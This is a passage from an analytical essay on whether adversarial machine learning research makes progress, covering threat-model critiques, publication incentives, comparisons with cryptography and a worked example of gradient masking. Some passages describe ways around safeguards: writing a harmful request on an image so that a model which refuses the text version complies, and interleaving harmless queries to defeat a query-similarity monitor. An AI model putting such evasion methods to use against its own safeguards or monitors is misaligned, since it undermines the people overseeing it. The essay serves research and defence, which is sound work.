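Later work connects the result more closely to older methods. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance because of adversarial training. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning steps. Researchers took about six months to find and test the hidden assumption that attackers could not see these steps, which suggests that they kept the habit of questioning threat models when they moved to language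 models.

### How Rando and colleagues answer the optimists

In their position paper, Rando and colleagues dispute four optimistic views, including the view that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack. They reply by distinguishing average cases from worst cases and by arguing that researchers can't evaluate defences well enough to track progress. The second argument also undermines their own title, because measurements that poor can't rule out progress either. Davies measures progress by how long a skilled team needs to break a model, which is rough but closer to the worst case than a score on known jailbreaks.

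Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. Rando and colleagues also discuss a newer method, which detects patterns in a model's internal activity that precede harmful answers and uses them to prevent those answers. They reply that similar methods seemed able to detect adversarial images until newer attacks defeated them, and that other researchers have already found failures in the language-model versions. This warning is sensible, but it is also an argument from elimination. Rando and colleagues are using the broken image defences to judge a new idea, and optimists say this is how those defences are useful.

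Some developers hope that combining several imperfect safeguards will make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this has clearly helped to protect users, but object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous, reproducible testing. Layered safeguards don't have to be secret, though. Davies's team has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks on their safeguards, so at least some outsiders can test them. Other researchers usually can't repeat those tests, so the objection is a stronger argument about public knowledge than about product safety.

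The remaining view is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues see some value in studying real systems, but say that if researchers can't make progress on carefully limited problems, there is "little hope" for the broader ones. Carlini and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that a model that fails against tiny changes to a picture will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

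That is plausible for a model on its own, but a company can also watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and repair a weakness after someone finds it. These measures may make real attacks much harder to carry out even if the image problem is never solved.

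## The case that the field chose the wrong problems and rewards

Pessimists and optimists about the cycle mostly argue over how much robustness the field has gained. Other critics object to the problem the field chose. They doubt that anyone was ever going to attack a system by changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They think researchers wrote so many papers about that attacker because the problem was easy to score and reviewers rewarded the wrong kinds of work. If they are right, we can learn little from changes in robust accuracy about whether machine learning has become more secure.

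### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went looking for such an attacker. They sorted attackers by what each one may submit to the classifier, and tried to match every type to a real product:

- **Any input at all.** A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.
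- **Any input that carries certain content.** A spammer can write any message that still delivers the advertisement.
- **Any input that doesn't look suspicious.** Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards will accept as an ordinary face.
- **A given input, with its content preserved.** Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
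- **A given input, with no visible difference.** They found no compelling example.

The last type most closely matches the usual research rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent papers that used these rules, many of which gave security as the motive.

They also examined the attack scenarios in such papers. In the most common one, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. But the attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate.

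An attacker can also change nothing and submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and many defences make it easier because they reduce ordinary accuracy. In figures that Eykholt and colleagues later published for a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, adversarial training raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 2.25% to 51.59% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60%. The defended model therefore misclassified about 17% of unaltered pictures, compared with 7% for the undefended one.

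Which model is better depends on how often attackers turn up. If they are behind a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × ordinary accuracy + p × robust accuracy

With these figures, the defended model does better only if p is above about 17.5%. A spam filter may well face that many attacks, but most image classifiers probably don't. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, though an attacker will usually pick the more serious ones.

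Gilmer and colleagues then tested the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, which nobody had broken within its stated limit on perturbations. When they let the attacker change the background without limit but kept the digit intact, robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries. Neither result refutes the defence, because both attacks went beyond the stated limit. But a person would still read the digit easily, so the results show that solving the standard problem gives little protection against attacks outside its rules.

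### The reply that small changes are a necessary test

Few of the leading researchers thought the small-change rule was realistic. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped a solution would carry over to other problems. In their 2019 testing guide, Carlini and colleagues call the rule "highly limited" but defend it as a necessary condition, since an attacker who is allowed to make large changes can also make small ones.

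The guide also gives reasons for the research that don't involve an attacker, such as estimating how a system behaves in the worst case, or measuring how far machine vision still is from human vision. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempt work with such motives from their criticism. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise treats tiny changes as a matter of robustness rather than security. Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2018 critique and the 2019 guide, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The two papers differ on whether work on the toy problem helps with the real one.

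The argument from necessity holds only for attackers who can make the small changes. Someone who holds a printed sign up to a camera can't set individual pixel values, and a fraudster who can't see the model's gradient may never find the right changes. Even a necessary condition is a good research target only if meeting it helps with the rest of the problem. Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the best solutions essentially optimised the score directly and did not seem to generalise, so work on the toy problem had not yet helped as hoped.

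They suggested testing models on kinds of change the defender had not trained on. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later took a similar approach with eighteen new attacks, and identified several defence strategies that help against attacks not used in training. This weakens the argument for concentrating on one rule because it was measurable, since broader rules turned out to be measurable too.

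### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence from industry, where four of the six authors worked. They found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was unsure about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to check.

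Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest by hand (100 pages, according to Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's own products by attacking them). There, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. These techniques are decades old but still confused a modern detector.

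The sample contained only pages about which the detector was unsure, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they can't settle whether real attackers compute gradients, and write in their slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Some later papers repeat the finding without new evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of gradient-based attacks in practice.

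*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) adds new evidence from Microsoft's red team. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One model that usually refused a harmful request in text often complied when the team wrote the request on an image. These results show that attackers don't need gradients, but they can't show which techniques criminals use.

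Apruzzese and colleagues also explain why attacking a model differs from attacking a product. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones block attackers who send many attempts. Deep learning helps mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message made the difference. An academic researcher who sends thousands of inputs to a model and reads each answer faces neither the upper layers nor the delay.

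Researchers usually judge how efficient an attack is by counting the queries it sends, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. A criminal short of time might prefer the third-placed team's method. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

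Apruzzese and colleagues then checked 1,549 papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour. They say the past papers are individually correct and that the problem appears only when the papers are taken together.

Surveys of companies seem to support the charge that the research is remote from practice, but they are hard to interpret. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews in which one security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only two respondents chose adversarial examples as their top threat. But many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure against such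 attacks, so ignorance probably explains some of their lack of concern. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models, after researchers had published more than 2,300 papers in six years.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) reach a milder verdict in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They compared the six most studied attacks with how companies use AI, and found that every threat model applied somewhere, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had more access to information than is realistic. The evidence on problem choice seems to support this view, in that attackers like those in the literature do exist, but researchers made an unusual kind the default. Carlini came close to this view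 in his 2022 "crisis" talk, where he asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and called for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

### Generous to attacks, strict with defences

Eykholt and colleagues link the shortage of useful defences to the choice of problem. If the attacker can see the whole model and query it without limit, a defender can do little except change the model itself or filter its inputs. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in IBM's widely used testing toolbox do one or the other. The standard threat model does not account for protections outside the model, such as limits on queries.

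Their main example is an attack by Xu and colleagues, published at a leading security conference in 2023, on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who can see inside the detection model and hides one improper request among innocent-looking ones. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would obtain the security department's model. Another version of the attack assumes knowledge of only 30% of the week's access log, but that is still about 24,749 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Counting colleagues' requests would add some, but far too few to make up the difference.

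Eykholt and colleagues tested whether a monitor could stop a black-box attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Without monitoring, the attack eventually succeeded in all 100 trials. They added a detector that stores the last 50 queries and raises an alarm when two are suspiciously similar, because an attack's successive queries tend to resemble each other. With the detector, the attack succeeded in only 13 of 100 trials. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector raised no false alarms.

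An attacker who suspects a monitor can send harmless pictures between attempts. With 15 rounds of these, the attacker won 19 trials, and with more than 35 rounds it almost always won. By the field's usual standard, the defence is broken. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker has to pay for the extra queries and guess the length of the detector's memory, which gives the defender time to react. They also concede that an attacker might use harmless queries to train a copy of the model and attack that instead. Whether the monitor is worth having depends on how much money and labour these workarounds would take a real attacker, which Eykholt and colleagues did not measure either.

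### What reviewers reward

In his 2020 essay on the thirteen broken defences, Carlini gave three reasons why conferences kept accepting defences that didn't work. Defences are hard to evaluate, especially for people from machine learning who aren't used to thinking like an attacker. There are too few qualified reviewers. Finally, each of the three largest machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defences, so some were bound to reach reviewers who couldn't spot the flaws. If a conference received 75 flawed defences and each had a 3% chance of getting past its reviewers, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.97^75, or about 90%.

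The remaining reason is that authors gain nothing by trying hard to break their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defence and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely publish. Carlini doesn't accuse anyone of cheating, but good attacks take time, and people with limited time have little reason to spend it making their own paper unpublishable.

He was most concerned about scope. As far as he could tell, reviewers accepted a defence only if it claimed high accuracy under every threat model. Papers making such claims were "just incorrect and broken", while reviewers rejected good papers that claimed protection against a more limited attacker. This favoured overconfident authors over honest ones with modest results.

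Attack researchers may face similar pressure to report dramatic results. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) found that phishers' most likely evasion attempts degraded detectors by only 3% to 10%, and that some detectors were immune to the most realistic attempts. They opened their conference talk by asking whether the audience had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective. An attack that needs few resources and has a small effect can still be profitable for a criminal who sends millions of messages, but it makes a less impressive paper than one that succeeds every time.

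### Counting attack and defence papers

The most systematic evidence on rewards comes from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (May 2026), by Youqian Zhang of Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Zhang took 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, a kind of survey that security conferences publish, and classified each work they cite by its main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper. Eleven of the 16 surveys cited more attack papers than defence papers.

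The split differs sharply by where the papers appeared. Subtracting the security and AI venues from the totals gives the row for preprints and other venues:

| Where the paper appeared | Attack | Defence | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| All | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

Attack papers outnumbered defence papers at all four major security conferences, with ratios ranging from 1.95:1 at ACM CCS to 3.5:1 at USENIX Security. The large machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had slightly more defence papers, but computer-vision conferences had far more attack papers. The gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It seems to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns that recent work takes years to appear in surveys.

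Zhang also collected counts from further surveys on subjects such as deepfakes, model theft and language models. Zhang gives their number as 21 in the text but lists 24 in the appendix, 21 of which have a count of attack papers. Those 21 cited an average of 41.8 attack papers, and the 19 with a count of defence papers cited an average of 29.3 defence papers. Zhang calculated a ratio for 15 surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper.

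That average overstates the imbalance because a survey with five attacks per defence pulls it up much more than a survey with five defences per attack pulls it down. It also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data from a trained model, although the appendix lists 14 attack and 68 defence papers for it. Together, all 16 surveys with both counts list 641 attack papers and 442 defence papers, or 1.45 to 1.

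The size of the attacks' lead in the main count also depends heavily on which surveys are included. Before duplicates are removed, the 16 surveys cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 attacks per defence. One survey of black-box attacks supplies 172 of the attacks and only five of the defences, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.1. Leaving out a survey of certified robustness instead, which cites 162 defences and 19 attacks, raises the ratio to 1.9. Attacks still outnumber defences in both cases.

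Citation counts can't show why there are more attack papers than defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that they reflect how surveys present the field rather than everything it produces. They also leave out rejected papers, so they can't distinguish reviewer bias from a shortage of good defences. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 attack papers and only four defence papers on adversarial examples at two leading security conferences in 2023, but their count has the same limitation. Showing that reviewers favour attacks would require comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality.

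Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is still plausible. An attack paper has to show only one failure, perhaps under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and attackers without making the system slower or less accurate. Universities are also better placed to demonstrate a weakness than to maintain a protected product. Companies maintain such products but often keep their defences private, so there may be more defence than the published record shows.

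Zhang considers two objections at length. The first is that a young field may need more attack papers early on. Zhang replies that researchers have studied adversarial examples for years and that the gap widened as the field grew. The second is that defences already exist but still need the engineering to put them into products. Zhang largely concedes this and broadens the proposal to include deployment, maintenance and sharing what companies learn, because private defences don't add to public knowledge. Zhang doesn't say which changes to conferences or funding would help.

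### Too many bad defences, or too high a bar?

Critics of the reward system disagree about what reviewers get wrong. Carlini thought in 2020 that conferences accepted too many broken defences. Eykholt and colleagues think a defence now has to be "almost perfect", and Zhang agrees that few defences can meet that standard.

Eykholt and colleagues give two examples, both papers rejected from the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A reviewer of the first paper suspected that the defence was only a clever form of gradient masking, but had no attack that proved it. A reviewer of the second asked for an adaptive evaluation that the authors had already done. When the authors asked how to design a stronger attack, nobody answered.

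The second reviewer plainly failed the authors. The first is harder to fault, because so many defenders had mistaken gradient masking for robustness that suspicion was reasonable. Eykholt and colleagues say they do not judge whether the rejected defences worked, so their examples show that reviewers were suspicious but not that they were wrong.

Both complaints can still be true of the same conferences. If reviewers demand sweeping claims but can't check them, they will accept some defences that are wrong and reject others that are sound but limited. Demanding more of papers would then do little good, because authors would have to make even broader claims, and demanding less would let in more broken work.

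A better remedy is to judge each defence by the claim it makes. The claim that a monitor stops attackers who send many similar queries from one account is much narrower than the claim that a model resists every attacker, and reviewers can check it more easily. Carlini asked for papers that make narrow claims like this in 2020, and Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common in practice. Evaluations should still assume that the attacker knows the monitor exists. Otherwise a narrow threat model becomes an excuse for the static evaluations that made defensive distillation look strong.

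## What evidence would tell the positions apart

All three camps cite the same facts. For example, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. Pessimists conclude that the field repeats itself, optimists conclude that it has learned how to test defences, and critics of its incentives conclude that reviewers let weak work through. To settle the disagreement, each camp has to make a prediction that could turn out false and that the other camps don't share.

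| Question | Pessimists expect | Optimists expect | Critics of the field's problems and rewards expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do defences fail for new reasons? | Most new defences keep failing for reasons already published | The share that fail for a published reason falls towards zero | Known failures persist wherever reviewers don't check for them |
| Does robust accuracy rise under a fixed test? | It stays flat, or a better attack removes the gains | It rises, and better attacks remove little of the gain | It rises on the standard test but hardly at all against other kinds of change |
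| Do explanations predict new results? | Explanations come after the results and fit little else | Some explanations correctly predict results nobody had yet measured | They predict how tiny changes behave, and little about realistic attacks |
| Do later subfields avoid earlier mistakes? | Researchers on language models repeat them | They make fewer, and correct them sooner | They repeat them for as long as conferences reward the same papers |
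| Does attacking deployed systems cost more? | A skilled attacker needs about as much time and money as before | The cost rises, partly because of published research | The cost rises mainly through measures that researchers neglected, such as monitoring |

Some of these predictions overlap. Optimists and critics both expect robust accuracy on the standard test to rise, so a rise would count only against the pessimists. Only tests that change inputs in other ways can separate optimists from critics. Both groups also expect real attacks to become harder to carry out, and disagree only about why. In his 2022 "crisis" talk, Carlini treated general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack and robustness to practical attacks as separate goals. He wrote "we still have a chance!" under the last, so evidence that real attacks had become harder wouldn't refute him.

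The question about reasons for failure follows a distinction in Carlini's 2019 talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, between defences that existing attacks can break and defences that need a new attack. Carlini drew the history as two columns, in which each new idea for a defence at first required a new idea for an attack. By "New Idea 95", the attacker could "just reuse one". A shortage of new reasons for failure is ambiguous, because researchers might have found most of them already. The better measure is how many new defences fail for a reason their designers could have looked up.

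A fixed test has to use the same images and perturbation budget every year, but it also has to test old and new models against the same up-to-date attacks. Suppose a model scored 60% when it was published and scores 50% against today's best attack. A new model that scores 55% against today's attack is an improvement, although the published figures show a decline from 60% to 55%.

### How cryptographers chose AES

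Cryptography is a natural comparison because it also developed through some people proposing designs and others breaking them. Its best-known success is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose it.

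NIST called for designs in September 1997. Every design had to be public, royalty-free and able to handle the same block size and key lengths. Security mattered more than speed or simplicity. Fifteen designs from twelve countries qualified. Cryptographers attacked them and compared results at open conferences, and in August 1999 NIST cut the list to five. Over the next nine months, researchers submitted 37 papers to the final conference and 136 sets of public comments on the finalists. NIST chose a design called Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as a standard in November 2001.

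Carlini contrasted machine learning with AES for his 2022 audience, saying that AES was "basically perfect" in under six years. But its designers could already draw on about two decades of public attacks on the previous standard, DES, and on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of secrecy from the 1940s.

The competition also focused many of the world's best attackers on the same five designs, under the same rules, during the same nine months. Adversarial machine learning has produced plenty of papers but no effort quite so concentrated, and its attackers have spread their work over far more defences.

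Many proposals in cryptography are broken too. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 designs that entered a later NIST competition, for cryptography able to withstand quantum computers. He counted a design as broken if someone had publicly shown that breaking its smallest version was easier than finding a 128-bit AES key by search. By November 2023, researchers had broken 33 of the 69, 21 of them by the end of the first round. The 12 broken later included some that NIST had selected for further study. In the AES competition itself, researchers broke about a third of the entries within a year.

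A high rate of broken proposals is therefore weak evidence that a field is not making progress. It matters more whether people stop using the broken designs and whether the unbroken ones are good.

### What cryptographers call a break

"Broken" also means something much stricter in cryptography. Carlini, crediting the computer scientist David Evans, compared the odds of a successful attack in three fields:

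| Field | Odds when the defence works | Odds at which people call it broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^−128 | 2^−127 |
| Computer systems | 2^−32, about one in four billion | 2^−20, about one in a million |
| Machine learning | 2^−1, or one half | 2^0, or certainty |

Cryptographers can consider a cipher broken even when the attack on it is infeasible in practice, which is a stricter standard than in machine learning, where a defence can count as working even when half of all attacks succeed.

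Cryptographers take an attack seriously even when nobody can carry it out in practice, as the case of HAWK, a candidate for a digital-signature standard, shows. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK. It reduced the estimated number of elementary operations needed to break one version, HAWK-512, from 2^150 to 2^108, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. In the competition that Bernstein studied, NIST's minimum was the difficulty of finding a 128-bit AES key, which it estimates at 2^143 operations. Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations in practice, but HAWK was withdrawn about 17 hours after the attack became public, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June.

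By that standard, every entry on a leaderboard for image robustness would count as broken. Comparing how often breaks occur in the two fields therefore makes little sense without also comparing how much security remains after them.

### How cryptographers absorbed the lattice attack

In November 2026 an attack came closer to the standards in use. Anthropic reported a new quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two NIST standards meant to resist quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems of this kind. A newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers assessed the findings in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November.

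The attack exploits algebraic structure that makes these systems efficient. If designers enlarged each structured block, the system's resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks to gain security. Against these standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than methods that were already known. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

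The panel could therefore say which assumption had weakened, which systems relied on it and how far the attack was from working. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards, choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining systems that use different mathematics, and standardising more alternatives. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

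Experts still disagreed about how worried to be. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that structured lattice problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalled asking years earlier why NIST hadn't accepted larger keys in exchange for less structure. He saw no imminent danger, but pointed out that impractical algorithms often improve, and the panel expects this one to. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) thought the result should if anything raise confidence in the standards, since AI companies had evidently been attacking them and this was the best attack they had found. Aaronson and Valsorda broadly agree on what the attack can do now but differ over how much safety margin to want. Disputes about machine-learning defences often can't be narrowed to the question of margin, because nobody knows how close the best known attack comes to the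 best possible one.

Cryptography's own record is also in question. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that, according to US agencies, AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries that affected some cryptography already in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda infers from the official advice that some widely used elliptic-curve systems are weaker than people thought, but the agencies have not confirmed this. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that when confidence is based on years of failed attacks, researchers must keep reassessing it as attackers' tools improve. The same applies to the image defences that have survived, since their reputation also rests largely on the failures of human attackers.

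### Is the comparison fair?

People design ciphers, whereas a classifier's rule comes from training. Rijndael's designers chose every step of the cipher, which repeats a short sequence of steps 10, 12 or 14 times depending on the key length. A designer who wants a larger safety margin can usually add repetitions, which makes the cipher slower but no less correct. Adversarial training, by contrast, usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. When the lattice attack exploited a particular structure, cryptographers knew where that structure was and could fall back on systems without it, but nobody knows how to remove the corresponding weakness from an image classifier.

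A cipher also has a secret key, whereas a classifier has nothing left to hide from an attacker with white-box access.

The two fields also have different goals. One question in the call for AES designs was how far a cipher's output was indistinguishable from random, according to *AES*, a web page about the competition. That is a mathematical property, while the right label for a picture depends on what people see in it. In his 2021 talk, Carlini showed pictures that had the same measured distance from an original, apparently to illustrate how poorly such distances match human judgement. He then claimed, "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Shannon had given cryptographers a precise definition of secrecy, and Carlini seems to have meant that robustness researchers still lack an equally good definition of their own goal. He added that classifiers also fail on natural changes in their inputs, even without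 an attacker, a problem that ciphers don't have.

These differences make cryptography an unfair standard for how robust models should be by now, but a fairer one for how a field should respond when an attack succeeds. Even without a perfect defence, machine-learning researchers can agree on what failed, abandon whatever relied on it and keep the rest.

If Carlini is right that the field is "pre-Shannon", better explanations may also matter more at this stage than a few points of robust accuracy, so it is important to be able to tell whether an explanation is good.

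### Lakatos's test for a line of research

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos assessed whether research was making progress by judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*. The theories share core claims that researchers protect, along with auxiliary assumptions that they may change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each new theory predicts unexpected facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if it yields no successful new predictions, for example because each change only explains away the last failure.

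Lakatos's example of success was Halley's comet. Halley calculated its orbit from Newton's laws and part of its path, and the comet came back as he had predicted, about 76 years after he observed it.

In adversarial machine learning, the protected core might be the claim that a neural network can classify pictures correctly under every tiny change. Each defence adds an assumption about how to achieve this, for instance by making the network's output smoother. When an attack breaks a defence, the designers may patch it. If the patch stops that attack but leads to no new predictions, the programme is degenerating. If the designers' explanation of the failure correctly predicts which untested defences will fail, the programme is progressive, and the broken defence contributed to its progress.

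A correct prediction supports a position only if people who hold rival positions would not have made it too. The prediction that most new defences will fail therefore gives the pessimists little support, because optimists who know the history of cryptography would also make it. Mądry's group took a risk with their 2017 conjecture about attacks that use only gradients, since anyone who found a much better attack of that kind could have refuted it.

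Lakatos's criterion lets researchers keep a theory despite some contrary evidence. Astronomers kept Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit didn't fit it, and Lakatos thought they were right to. A degenerating programme can also recover, so any verdict is provisional, and the programme's defenders can always ask for more time. It would help to write each prediction down before anyone has the result, and to set a date for judging it. The predictions about adversarial machine learning mostly don't meet this standard, because people formed the three positions after seeing much of the evidence.

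Lakatos's criterion is also better suited to judging explanations than devices. A filter that stops attackers can be worth having even if nobody learns anything from it, so the criterion is little help in judging whether products are safer.

### Obstacles to an answer

Attackers choose their targets, so published breaks are not a random sample of defences. An attacker may pick a defence that looks weak to save time, or one that looks strong to make a more impressive paper, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Even if Tramèr and colleagues had drawn their thirteen defences at random, the failure of all thirteen would leave some doubt about how rare sound defences are. If one defence in five were sound, a random thirteen would include no sound ones about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

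Bernstein's figures suggest that how much attention a design gets from attackers can strongly affect whether it is broken. Of the 48 designs that survived the first round, researchers later broke 10 of the 28 that NIST selected for the second, but only 2 of the 20 that it did not select. NIST may have chosen badly, but cryptographers probably also spent less time on designs that had dropped out. Bernstein avoided picking convenient cases by studying every design in a well-known competition. Researchers could do something similar in machine learning by attacking every defence accepted at one conference in one year.

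The evidence and the pessimism also come from many of the same people. Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on the study of thirteen defences and later wrote the paper "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress" with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang. This overlap hardly weakens the evidence that the defences were broken, since other people can rerun the attacks and nearly all the defenders accepted the results. But several pessimistic talks and papers may reflect the opinion of the same few people. People who spend years breaking defences know the failures well, but their experience may also make failure look more typical than it is.

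However, they don't all have the same interests. Aleksander Mądry, whose group developed the most successful defence, helped break the thirteen defences. On the 2026 paper, Rando and Carlini listed their employer as Anthropic, whose safeguards optimists cite as evidence of progress.

Results from different years are hard to compare because the systems and problems being studied change. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update language models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats an old attack may be testing a different system. Sometimes the problem changes but keeps its name. "Machine unlearning" first meant making a model behave as if it had never seen a particular training example, and researchers found exact solutions. With language models, it often means removing everything the model knows about a subject, such as biological weapons, so that the knowledge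 stays removed even if an attacker can retrain the model. Failure on this newer problem is not evidence against the earlier progress.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the cycle. Any improvement in robustness might have come anyway from better training data or larger models, and even if models haven't improved, they might have been worse without the research. Cryptographers have the same gap in their evidence. Bernstein found no quantitative studies of whether open competitions reduce security risks, and his own study has no comparison with designs chosen in other ways.

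Comparisons within machine learning can provide some of the missing evidence. Some subfields adopted adaptive attacks early and others late, so researchers could check whether published claims held up better in the early ones. But the subfields also differ in other ways, and researchers in a subfield with easier problems might both test more carefully and get better results. A stronger comparison would take random samples of defences from a single subfield, before and after its conferences began to require adaptive attacks, and test both samples against the same modern attacks.

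## Whether image-classifier defences keep failing for the same reasons

If researchers learn from broken defences, fewer new defences should fail for reasons already published. The best-documented reason is gradient masking, which made defensive distillation look strong in 2016. A toy example shows how a defence can hide the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

### How rounding hides the slope

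A simple classifier might use only four pixel values. It adds the first two, subtracts the last two, and labels the picture "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture with the values 138, 138, 134 and 134 scores 8, so it is labelled "cat". An attacker may change each value by up to 8. The score's slope is +1 for the first two values and −1 for the others, so darkening the first two pixels and brightening the others lowers the score. Changing each value by 3 in this way gives 135, 135, 137 and 137, which scores −4 and is labelled "dog".

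Suppose the defender rounds every value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees it, hoping to remove small changes. The original picture becomes 144, 144, 128 and 128, and scores 32. If the attacker nudges the first value from 138 to 138.01, it still rounds to 144 and the score doesn't change. The slope is zero for all four values, so it gives an attack that follows the slope no direction for changing them, and a tester who runs this attack will report that it never succeeds.

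But the picture with the values 135, 135, 137 and 137 is still within the budget. It rounds to 128, 128, 144 and 144, which scores −32, so the defended classifier also calls it a dog. Rounding removed the slope that led to the adversarial example, but not the example itself. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same illusion of security in networks whose internal numbers are heavily rounded. A rounding step has zero slope almost everywhere, but an attacker can get around this by preparing the attack on a smooth copy of the model.

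There is also a way to attack the defended classifier directly. Rounding to multiples of 16 moves a value by 8 steps at most, so the rounded picture is always close to the original. When calculating the slope, and only then, the attacker can pretend that the rounding step returns its input unchanged. If g is the rounding and f is the classifier, the approximation is

slope of f(g(x)) at x ≈ slope of f at g(x)

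In the toy case this gives +1, +1, −1 and −1 again. The first step leaves the defended score at 32, but by the third step all four values have crossed a rounding boundary. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this method as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In a real network each approximate slope is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but over many steps the approximation is good enough. The attack must still use the real rounding when the network computes its answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the smooth substitute there too made the attack far weaker or useless against two defences.

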